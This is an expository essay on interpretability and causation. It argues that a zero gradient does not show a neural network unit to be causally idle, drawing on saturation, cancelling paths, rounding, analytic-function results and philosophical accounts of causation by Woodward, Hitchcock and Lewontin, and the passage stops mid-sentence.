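# Does a zero gradient show that a unit in a neural network is causally idle?

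## The inference from a zero gradient to an idle unit

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, its input, into another, its output. For example, the input may be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of animal that the photograph could show. Researchers often want to know which parts of the input, or which components inside a trained network, were responsible for a particular output. One of their least computationally demanding tools is the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if an input or internal component changed very slightly. A zero gradient can suggest that the input or component is causally idle, meaning that it plays no causal role in producing the output. Whether this follows depends on what a gradient measures and on what "idle" means. The meaning of "idle" is less settled.

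### A network as a chain of functions

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit holds a single number, its activation. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) breaks the calculation of an activation into two steps. First, the unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation. Then an activation function turns the pre-activation into the activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

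ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU unit receives the activations 0.5 and 2, with weights 3 and −1 and a bias of −1, its pre-activation is 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, so its activation is 0 and the unit is inactive on this input. Another common activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1.

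Each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input, so the network is a chain of nested functions. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives one score per class. Another function, softmax, usually turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Every probability therefore depends on every score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen. Any statement about a gradient has to specify which of these numbers is the output.

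### From slope to influence

The derivative of a function at a point is the slope of its graph there. To find it, change x by a small amount ε, divide the resulting change in the output by ε, and see what value the ratio approaches as ε shrinks towards zero:

f′(x) = lim (f(x + ε) − f(x)) / ε, as ε → 0.

ReLU has slope 1 wherever its input is positive and slope 0 wherever it is negative. The sigmoid is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4, and it flattens on both sides; at z = 10 the slope is about 0.00005. A function of many variables has a derivative, or slope, for each variable with the others held fixed, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives. The backpropagation algorithm computes the entire list in a single backward pass through the network, so gradients take little compute.

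Simonyan and colleagues used this list to make what they called a saliency map, a picture in which the brightness of each pixel shows the size of the class score's derivative with respect to it. They began with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the derivatives to rank pixels by "influence". Unlike the weights of a linear model, which hold for changes of any size, these derivatives describe the network only near the given image.

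Later descriptions of the map differ in how far they go beyond its definition. *SmoothGrad* (2017) stays close to the definition, saying that the map represents how much difference "a tiny change in each pixel" would make. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at", which suggests that the network ignores a pixel with a zero gradient.

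Researchers have extended this inference from pixels to components inside language models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and adjusting such components, recommends gradient scores as a quick screen before slower experiments that alter components one by one. If researchers drop a component because its score is near zero, they never run the experiment that could have shown the score to be misleading. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that removing some low-gradient components did serious damage.

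### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model gives causal claims about a network a precise meaning. It consists of variables, some of which take their values from outside the model, and a function that computes each remaining variable from others. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for Z with the constant z′ and leaves every other function unchanged. Those functions then determine the values of the variables downstream of Z.

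A neural network already has the form of a structural causal model. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, prove that every feedforward network (one in which activations flow only from earlier layers to later ones) has a corresponding model of this kind. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat the input as what comes from outside, and the activations and outputs as the variables that the functions determine. To intervene on a unit, an experimenter runs the network up to that unit, replaces its activation with another number, and continues the calculation.

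McGrath and colleagues point out that the causal model of a neural network is known with complete certainty, down to the individual parameter. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to guess at the causal graph and can seldom intervene at will. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model. So when people disagree about whether a unit is idle, either they mean different things by "idle" or nobody has yet worked out what the known functions imply.

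In this framework, a gradient also describes an intervention, but a vanishingly small one rather than a change to a specific new value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define an individual causal effect as the change in output when one entry of an input is set to a new value. If the new value differs from the old by ε, dividing the effect by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the partial derivative. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nonetheless deny that gradients capture an input's causal influence, partly because of flat regions, which are ranges of values over which changing a variable leaves the output the same or nearly so.

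Their derivation assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, which is often false outside the network. In a model that scores loan applications, for example, being ten years older might raise an applicant's income, and a derivative with respect to age that holds income fixed omits this effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore classes gradients as measures of association that become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This caution concerns causes in the world and applies much less to a unit inside the network, because the network's graph contains every route from the unit to the output.

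### Three derivatives that are easy to confuse

An input x feeds into a unit with activation h, and the network's output is y. Three different rates of change relate these quantities. The unit's sensitivity to the input, dh/dx, is how fast h changes as x changes. The output's sensitivity to the unit, dy/dh, is how fast y changes when an intervention changes h directly. The output's sensitivity to the input, dy/dx, is how fast y changes as x changes.

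Captum, a widely used software library, keeps them apart. As Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, explain, it has separate families of methods for attributing a hidden unit to the inputs, an output to the hidden units, and an output to the inputs. When x reaches y only through h, the chain rule of calculus connects the three:

dy/dx = dy/dh × dh/dx.

With several paths, each contributes a product of this kind, and the products are added together. With a single path, a zero on the left means that at least one factor on the right is zero, but it doesn't show which one.

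Some scores for hidden units combine the output's sensitivity to the unit with the unit's sensitivity to the inputs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes one that multiplies these two sensitivities for each input, then multiplies the result by that input's distance from a reference value. This score is zero for a unit that has stopped responding to the inputs, even if the unit strongly affects the output.

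### A network with one ReLU

The standard example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It is a network with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The unit's pre-activation is 1 − x, its activation is h = ReLU(1 − x), and the output is y = 1 − h. The output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x.

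| | At x = 0 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation, 1 − x | 1 | −1 |
| Activation, h | 1 | 0 |
| Output, y | 0 | 1 |
| Unit's sensitivity to the input, dh/dx | −1 | 0 |
| Output's sensitivity to the unit, dy/dh | −1 | −1 |
| Output's sensitivity to the input, dy/dx | 1 | 0 |

Increasing x, the only input, from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a saliency map would give x no weight. This mismatch led Sundararajan and colleagues to propose integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the path from one input value to the other.

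The same problem arises without the sharp corner in ReLU. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. The slope never reaches exactly zero, but 0.034 would look much like zero on a heatmap.

### The argument in steps

Applied to the input of this little network, the reasoning from a zero gradient to idleness runs as follows.

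1. The derivative of the output with respect to x is zero at x = 2.
2. So small changes to x make no difference here.
3. So no change to x makes a difference here.
4. So x is causally idle.

The derivative is a limit as changes in the input shrink to zero. The claim that small changes have no effect concerns changes of some definite size, so it requires the function to be flat for some distance around the point as well as at the point itself. The function in the example meets this requirement, because the output stays at 1 for any x from 1 upwards. Dropping the word "small" makes the claim much stronger, because it then covers x = 0 as well as x = 1.9.

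The earlier steps in the argument concern what the output would be if x had a different value, which calculus or a few extra runs of the network can settle. The final step, that x is idle, is a claim about what x does. It requires a further premise, that a variable does causal work only if some change to it would make a difference, and computation cannot establish that premise.

Another mistake is to conclude that a unit does nothing because the unit, or the output, has stopped responding to an input. In the table, at x = 2, the activation h does not respond to x, but the output y responds to h as strongly as it ever does. With x held at 2, raising h from 0 to 0.1 lowers y from 1 to 0.9, and setting h to 1 lowers y to 0. The zero gradient describes how h responds to x, but whether h is idle depends on how y responds to h.

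### Four things that "idle" can mean

Even when the right derivative has been computed, the conclusion that a variable is idle is ambiguous. It may mean that the variable never affects the output, whatever the input and whatever value an intervention gives the variable. Sundararajan and colleagues use this sense when they require zero attribution for any variable on which the function "does not depend (mathematically)". A single case in which changing the variable changes the output refutes the claim that it is idle in this sense. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). At the point (0, 0) both derivatives are zero, but raising x₁ to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1. The philosopher James Woodward similarly requires, roughly, that some change to a cause would make a difference in some circumstances.

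A weaker claim is that the variable does not matter on this input, meaning that no replacement value for it would change the output while the input stays fixed. Suppose that a network's output is the product of two units' activations, h and g. On an input where g is zero, the output is zero whatever the value of h. On another input, where g is 5, changing h by 1 changes the output by 5. So h is idle on the first input but not over the whole domain.

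People may also mean that the variable contributed nothing to this output. Philosophers ask whether the variable's value was an actual cause of the outcome that occurred. Attribution methods measure the contribution as a number, each by its own rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, counts an internal feature as a positive contributor when it is active and the output's derivative with respect to it is large and positive, though it advises using such attributions to generate hypotheses, not to certify them. Sundararajan and colleagues always define a contribution relative to a baseline, the reference value with which their method compares the actual one. In the one-ReLU network with x at 2, the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0, and the method must attribute all of that difference to x. With a baseline of 1.5, the output is 1 at both values,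 so there is no difference to attribute.

An engineer who wants a smaller network is more likely to use "idle" to mean that the unit can be removed without loss. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero, its average, or some other uninformative value. Ablation tests only one or a few replacements, whereas the claim that a unit does not matter on a given input covers every possible replacement. The result also depends on what counts as loss, which may be a change in one output or a drop in accuracy over thousands of inputs.

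The hidden unit in f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how much these meanings differ. At x = 2 its activation is already zero, so ablating it to zero changes nothing, and the unit can be removed without loss on this input. It cannot be removed over the whole domain, because at x = 0 the same ablation changes the output from 0 to 1. The unit still matters at x = 2, since setting its activation to 1 would lower the output to 0. It is harder to say whether the unit contributed to the output of 1 by staying at zero, and neither the ablation nor the derivative settles that question.

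## Where zero gradients come from and what each kind implies

A derivative can be zero for at least seven reasons, and only one of them, true independence, means the variable is idle over the whole domain. The table gives a small example of each. Its last column shows the result of a finite change to the variable, which reveals any dependence.

| Source of the zero | Case | Derivative | Effect of a finite change |
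|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | sigmoid(z) at z = 10 | 0.00005 | z = 0 gives 0.5 instead of nearly 1 |
| Inactive ReLU | ReLU(z) at z = −2 | 0 | z = 3 gives 3 instead of 0 |
| Losing input of a maximum | max(a, b) at a = 5, b = 3, with respect to b | 0 | b = 7 gives 7 instead of 5 |
| Stationary point | x² at x = 0 | 0 | x = 1 gives 1 instead of 0 |
| Cancellation between paths | 3x − ReLU(3x) at x = 1 | 0 | x = −1 gives −3 instead of 0 |
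| True independence | 2x₁ + 0·x₂, with respect to x₂ | 0 | None, for any value of x₂ |
| Rounding | sigmoid(z) at z = 18, in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 as computed; really 0.000000015 | z = 0 gives 0.5 instead of 1 |

### Saturated units, inactive units and losing inputs

A saturated sigmoid unit has a small slope, close to e^(−z) for large z, but the slope never reaches zero. The output may still respond strongly to changes in a saturated unit's value, but if the saturation comes after the unit, the output no longer responds to small changes in that value. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) describe a hidden unit h = 2x whose value the network then caps at 1. At x = 1, the unit holds 2 and the output is 1. Small changes in h don't affect the output, but setting h to 0 reduces the output to 0.

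Trained networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random photographs, brightened each one gradually from black to its normal level, and recorded the top class's probability in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. The probability levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them at only a fifth of normal brightness. The raw class scores and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off as well, so softmax alone does not explain the effect. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradient of an important feature becomes tiny once the network has learned the feature well, because the input then lies far from the point where the classification would change.

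The gradient that remains after saturation can also be large at pixels that don't support the prediction. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability of "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

Inactive ReLU units and losing inputs to a max have slopes of exactly zero, and we know how far the input must rise before the output changes. A ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −2 stays at zero until the pre-activation has risen by 2. In max(5, 3), raising the second input has no effect until it passes 5. Whether a ReLU unit that stays at zero can itself be a cause is a separate question.

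Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which behave similarly to a maximum. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and runs only the k experts with the highest scores. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice of experts is a piecewise constant function of the scores. The choice stays the same until a change in the ranking switches it abruptly. Suppose a layer runs one of two experts, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and outputs of 5 and −5. The layer's output is 5, and its derivative with respect to the lower score is zero, but raising that score by 0.2 changes the output to −5.

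Some of these layers weight the chosen experts by a softmax over all the scores, which gives the scores of the unchosen experts a nonzero gradient. Standard training leaves out the term for how the scores affect which experts are chosen, so that gradient reflects only their effect on the weights.

### Stationary points, cancelling paths and true independence

At a stationary point, such as the bottom of a dip, the graph is level but need not be flat nearby. GELU, an activation function common in language models, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its lowest value is about −0.170, near z = −0.75, where the slope is zero. Moving z to −1 raises the activation to −0.159, and moving it to −0.5 raises it to −0.154. Since even small changes in z change the activation, the argument from a zero gradient to idleness fails at its second step.

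Cancellation requires a variable that reaches the output by more than one path. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) writes the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths. Each path whose units are all active contributes the product of its weights to the derivative, and these products can have opposite signs. Take

y = 3x − h, where h = ReLU(3x).

At x = 1, the unit's activation h is 3 and the output y is 0. The direct path contributes 3 to dy/dx and the path through the unit contributes 3 × (−1) = −3, so dy/dx is zero. But dy/dh is −1, and ablating the unit to zero changes y from 0 to 3, so the unit is not idle on this input. Such cancellation also occurs in language models, where it can cause a gradient-based screen to miss a component.

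When x is negative, h is inactive and y equals 3x, so y does depend on x over the domain as a whole. Adding a second unit, ReLU(−3x), to the output makes y equal 0 for every x, so the gradient with respect to x is zero everywhere. Ablating h at x = 1 still changes y from 0 to 3. An output's independence from an input therefore does not show that the units between them are idle.

More often, true independence comes from how a network is wired. A typical language model processes text from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its internal state at one token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so its derivative with respect to any later token is zero on every text.

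Where a path does exist, exact independence is rare. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a result about transformers with smooth components such as GELU. After random initialisation and any finite number of ordinary training steps, two different prompts produce different states at the last token with probability one. Replacing any single token therefore changes that state, though perhaps only slightly. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

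### Zeros produced by the computer

Computers store most numbers only approximately. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2^(−24), which is about 0.00000006 less than 1, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. At z = 18,

1 − sigmoid(18) = 1 / (1 + e^18) ≈ 0.000000015.

This is less than half the gap, so the computer stores the activation as exactly 1. Software usually calculates the sigmoid's slope as activation × (1 − activation), using the stored activation. The result is 1 × 0 = 0.

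32-bit numbers can be as small as about 10^(−38), so they can represent the true slope of 0.000000015. The information is lost when the activation rounds to 1. At z = −18 the true slope is the same, but the computer calculates it correctly because the activation is then 0.000000015, and 32-bit numbers are spaced closely enough near zero to represent it.

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so software also has to supply a value there. TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0, according to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020), which treats any other number as equally acceptable. This convention can produce a false zero even where the whole function has a well-defined slope. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, whose slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 the software adds two zeros and returns 0.

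Rounding makes it common to land exactly on a corner. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) compares the gradients obtained with the slope at the corner set to 0 and to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the choice changed the gradients for 40% of the randomly drawn weight settings. It changed them for all of the settings in 16-bit arithmetic and for none in 64-bit.

Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, prove that for almost any function on the numbers a computer can store, there is a network that computes it exactly while backpropagation returns zero at every input. Computed gradients can therefore be entirely uninformative. The theorem covers networks with ReLU, GELU, sigmoid or tanh units. This could not happen in exact arithmetic, because the derivative depends only on the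 function, not on how the network calculates it.

### What follows from a zero at a point, in a region and everywhere

A zero gradient at one point guarantees only that the effect of a change ε shrinks faster than ε as ε approaches zero. It does not determine the effect of any finite change.

A zero gradient throughout an open region, meaning one in which every point has some room around it in every direction, supports a stronger conclusion. By the mean value theorem, if the derivative with respect to x is zero throughout the region, changing x alone doesn't affect the output as long as x doesn't leave the region along the way. Small changes to x therefore make no difference, and how small they must be depends on the distance to the region's edge.

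If the derivative exists and is zero at every point, the output does not depend on x. A derivative that is zero at almost every point does not guarantee this. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary classifier, which rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255. The classifier works almost as before, but its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. A test that samples gradients at random points will therefore find only zeros and treat the classifier as a constant function. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the function continuous, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will still almost always miss them.

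Quantising a network, which means rounding its numbers to save memory and computation, creates the same kind of staircase. *StableQAT* (2026) explains that the rounding function's zero slope would stop training, so the usual method replaces it with a slope of 1 in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is useful for training, but it is not the derivative of the quantised network.

A ReLU network's output is continuous and piecewise linear. If its derivative with respect to x is zero in every linear piece, the output does not depend on x, even if the derivative is undefined where pieces meet, because the output cannot jump there.

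For a hidden unit, "everywhere" must include every input and every value an intervention could give the unit. Suppose two units, h and g, both compute tanh(x), and the output is (h − g)². The units are equal on every input, so the output and its gradient with respect to h, 2(h − g), are always 0. But at x = 1 both units equal 0.76, and ablating h to zero raises the output to 0.58. No gradient computed on an unmodified run of this network would show that h matters.

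In exact arithmetic, a causally idle unit has a zero gradient because, as Sarpong and Commey note, the raw gradient is zero for every variable on which the function does not depend.

### Analytic and piecewise linear networks

The functions that make up a network determine what an exactly flat region implies about the rest of the domain. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, where t is the displacement from that point. *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (2023) cites the identity theorem for such functions. If two analytic functions agree on an open region of a connected domain, however small, they agree on the whole domain.

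The derivative of the output with respect to x is also analytic, so we can apply the theorem to it and the constant function 0. If the two agree throughout an open region, the derivative is zero everywhere and the output never depends on x.

The proof is easiest to see with one variable. If a function is zero on an interval, all its derivatives are zero there too, so every coefficient of its power series around a point in the interval is zero. The function is therefore zero wherever that series equals it. A new series centred near the end of this larger interval also has only zero coefficients and extends the interval further, and repeating this covers the whole domain. The argument requires more than derivatives of every order. The function that equals 0 for x ≤ 0 and e^(−1/x) for x > 0 has them all, but it is flat up to 0 and then rises. It is not analytic because no power series around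 0 matches it on both sides.

Tanh, sigmoid, exact GELU and softmax are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a transformer made of such parts is analytic in its weights and its input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adds SiLU, another smooth alternative to ReLU, to the suitable activation functions. In these networks, if a variable has an effect anywhere, the points where its derivative is exactly zero take up no volume, so a point chosen at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

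*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of the theorem for a single line in a proof. Suppose an experimenter fixes every input except x and establishes that the derivative with respect to x is exactly zero over some interval. If the network is analytic, x makes no difference at any value while the other inputs stay fixed. But x may matter once they change, as h does in the product h × g once g is no longer zero.

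A near-zero derivative supports none of these conclusions. The function sigmoid(20(x − 1)) is analytic, and its slope is below 5 × 10⁻⁸ for all x ≤ 0. But its value rises from almost 0 at x = 0 to almost 1 at x = 2.

The identity theorem requires a gradient that is exactly zero throughout an open region, and this has to be shown from the network's formula rather than a program's output. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed slope of the sigmoid is exactly 0 for every input z above 18, an unbounded open region. Applying the theorem to that computed zero would wrongly imply that the sigmoid does not depend on its input. When a program returns an exact zero for an analytic network, rounding or a missing connection is a more likely explanation than a chance stationary point.

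ReLU networks are analytic only in pieces. Each pattern of active and inactive units has its own region of input space, on which the network is a single linear function. The slope can be zero in one region and nonzero in the next. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 0 above it. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) mentions an extreme case, in which some inputs make an entire layer inactive. The output is then constant across several neighbouring regions.

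*Local and global topological complexity measures OF ReLU neural network functions* (2022) shows that, with random weights, the probability that a given input lies in a region where no input variable affects the output is at least 2^(−n), where n is the number of units in the last hidden layer. This lower bound is 1/8 for three units but less than one in a million for twenty. Flatness with respect to a single unit requires much less. If that unit has only one path to the output, one inactive ReLU further along the path is enough. Ruling out an effect at inputs outside the region would require proving that this ReLU is inactive over the whole domain.

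In a mixture-of-experts network, the pieces of the function may not even meet at their borders. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe a map that is smooth wherever the same experts run but can jump where the selection changes. The identity theorem therefore applies only up to the border, even if every expert is analytic. They also prove that, in their model, an input drifting at random eventually reaches such a border with probability one.

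### Probabilities and logits

Whether a gradient is zero can also depend on whether the output is a probability or a logit, the raw score before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit as p(1 − p). This derivative approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, regardless of how much a unit affects the logit.

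Suppose a classifier has two classes, "dog" with a logit of 4x and "cat" with a constant logit of 0. At x = 3, the logit for "dog" is 12 and its probability is 0.999994. The logit's derivative with respect to x is 4, while the probability's is 0.000025. A saliency map of the probability would make x look almost irrelevant, although setting x to 0 would lower the probability to 0.5.

Conversely, a logit gradient can be nonzero when x is idle with respect to the probabilities. If x contributed 4x to both logits, the derivative of each would be 4, but changing x would never change the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same probabilities but opposite rankings of the inputs by logit gradient. For this reason, they generally prefer probabilities, except with methods prone to vanishing gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based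 Explainers* (2025) raises the related objection that heatmaps based on logits can highlight parts of an image that belong to another class.

The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoids both problems in the example. With two classes, it equals the difference between the logits, so its slope is 4 when only the "dog" logit rises and 0 when both rise together. But it removes only the saturation caused by turning scores into probabilities, and GoogLeNet's raw scores also levelled off.

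Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much this choice matters when researchers use gradients to find the training documents behind a language model's answer. Researchers usually take the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, with respect to the model's weights. This gradient is (1 − p) times that of the negative log-odds, so it shrinks toward zero for tokens that the model predicts with confidence, including those that state the fact in question.

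Yu and colleagues trained models on invented facts so that they would know which documents were responsible. In one test that included misleading documents, a method that compares gradients directly found 1% of the responsible documents using cross-entropy and 35% using log-odds. It found all of them when it also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

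## Causal relevance over a range of values

Concluding from a zero gradient that a unit is idle means inferring "no change to x makes a difference" from "small changes to x make no difference". This inference is mathematically invalid, because a function can be flat around one value of x and change elsewhere. It also conflicts with a leading philosophical account of causation, on which a variable is a cause if some change to it would change the effect. That change can be of any size and can occur in circumstances other than the actual ones.

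### Woodward's definition of a cause

The best-known version of this account is James Woodward's interventionism, from the book *Making Things Happen* (2003). Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, quotes its definition of a direct cause. Relative to a chosen set of variables V, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in V stays fixed at some value. The intervention must take over control of X completely and must affect Y only by way of X. For a deterministic system such as a neural network, the definition requires that

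there are values x, x′ and z for which Y(x, z) ≠ Y(x′, z),

where z lists the values of all the other variables in V.

This requires that at least one pair of values of X lead to different values of Y under at least one setting of the other variables. To refute it, one would have to show that, for each z, Y(x, z) is the same for every x. A flat region shows only that Y is the same for values of x near the actual one, with z at its actual value. In the one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the outputs at x = 0 and x = 2 differ, which is enough to make x a cause, however far the plateau extends.

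Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* explains why Woodward also lets the background conditions vary. If a car's battery is dead, the motor won't start however much fuel is in the tank. The fuel level is still a cause of the motor's starting, because it makes a difference when the battery is charged. In the network whose output is h × g, the activation h is like the fuel and g is like the charge, so h counts as a cause of the output even on an input where g is zero. Varying the background also helps when an outcome has more causes than it needs, because changing one cause may have no effect unless another is absent.

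Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables V contains. In the one-ReLU network, the input x is a direct cause of the output y if V contains only x and y, but not if V also contains the hidden unit h, because changing x has no effect on y while h stays fixed.

### Total and contributing causes

Woodward calls X a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off the chain are held fixed at some values. He calls X a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y when no variable between them is held fixed, so that X influences Y along every route at once.

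The two notions come apart when routes cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a system in which X affects Y directly, with strength a, and also through Z, with strengths b and c:

Z = bX, Y = aX + cZ, and therefore Y = (a + bc)X.

If a = −bc, no intervention on X alone changes Y, so X is not a total cause of Y. But X is a direct cause of Y, since changing X while holding Z fixed changes Y.

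The routes also cancel in the network y = 3x − ReLU(3x) + ReLU(−3x). If an experimenter fixes the two ReLU units at their activations for x = 1 and raises x to 2, y rises from 0 to 3. The zero gradient shows that x is not a total cause of y, but it is not evidence against x being a contributing cause.

The standard example of opposing routes comes from Germund Hesslow (1976). Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, or blood clots in the blood vessels, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) presents the protective effect as larger among fertile, sexually active women who are under 35 and don't smoke, so that the pill lowers their overall risk. In Woodward's terms, the pill is a contributing cause along both routes. It is also a total cause, though a preventive one. If the two effects were equal in size, it would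 not be a total cause.

Hitchcock argues that different decisions call for different notions, so neither is the correct one. A woman who refuses the pill for fear of thrombosis, and then runs a high risk of pregnancy, has considered only one route when she needs the net effect. A manufacturer that wants a safer pill needs to know about the route that bypasses pregnancy, since it might eliminate that one. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether masking an input would change a network's output needs the net effect, while someone who wants to know how the network computes that output needs the effect along each route.

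### An effect is a difference between two values

These definitions only sort variables into causes and non-causes. To say how much X matters, we need two values of X and a background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x, in a background B that contains the values of Y's other causes, as

Y(do(X = x), B) − Y(do(X = x′), B).

In a linear equation, Y = aX + U, changing X by d changes Y by ad, whatever the starting value of X and the background U. A slope of zero therefore shows that X is idle. In a nonlinear function, the effect can depend on both the background and the two values of X being compared. In the one-ReLU network, for example, x = 2 has an effect when compared with 0 but not when compared with 1.5.

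The question "does x matter?" is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative to x = 2. Some philosophers think that causal claims in general are incomplete in this way. Hitchcock discusses an example of Fred Dretske's in which Susan steals a bicycle from a shop and the police arrest her. They would not have arrested her if she had bought the bicycle, but they would have if she had stolen a pair of skis instead. So stealing the bicycle caused her arrest in contrast with buying it, but not in contrast with stealing something else. According to Hitchcock, there is no fact about whether stealing the bicycle caused her arrest apart from such contrasts.

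Jonathan Schaffer and Robert Northcott add a contrast for the effect. In Northcott's *Causation and contrast classes* (2008), a full causal claim has the form "c rather than C′ causes e rather than E′", where c and e are the actual events and C′ and E′ are sets of alternatives to them. Northcott finds that such a claim is well defined only in uniform cases, where either all or none of the alternatives in C′ are suitably related to those in E′.

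Under this condition, x being 2 rather than below 1 caused the one-ReLU network to output 1 rather than something lower, because every x below 1 gives a lower output. Its being 2 rather than some other value above 1 did not cause this, because all of those values give 1. The claim that x being 2 "rather than any other value" caused the output isn't well defined, because it mixes alternatives that would have changed the output with alternatives that would not. The zero gradient at x = 2 concerns only the alternatives very close to 2.

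Averaging over the alternatives still requires choosing them. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, considers a drug trial in which patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. The moderate dose raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 compared with the placebo and lowers it by 0.5 compared with the strong dose. If half of the other patients get the placebo and half get the strong dose, they recover with probability 0.55 on average, so by that comparison the moderate dose hinders recovery. If the trial gave more than five placebos for every two strong doses, the moderate dose would appear to help, although the drug and the human body would be the same. An average over many replacement activations for a unit depends on their proportions in the same way.

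Paul Humphreys proposed comparing each cause with a neutral state, such as a placebo. Hitchcock objects that some variables have no suitable neutral state. If the neutral blood pressure is zero, then a dangerously high 180/120 counts as promoting survival, because people with no blood pressure are dead. If the neutral value is the healthiest one, 120/80, then 120/80 counts as irrelevant to survival, because it is compared with itself. Attribution methods that need a baseline require a similar choice.

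Hitchcock proposes that a variable's causal relevance to an effect is the entire function that gives the probability of the effect at each of the variable's values. Comparing any two values describes only part of this function, and a gradient describes only the part right around the actual value.

### Lewontin's distinction between variance and causes

Geneticists have long argued about a similar inference from a local measurement. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin argues against using heritability to predict how far a change in the environment could alter a trait. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin points out that a trait with a heritability of 1 can still change completely after a simple change in the environment, since otherwise inherited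 disorders of metabolism would be incurable.

Predicting the result of such a change requires the norm of reaction, a table that gives the phenotype (the observable trait) for each combination of genotype and environment. It plays the same role as the function Y(x, z) in Woodward's definition. The usual statistical method, analysis of variance, splits an individual's deviation from the population mean into parts:

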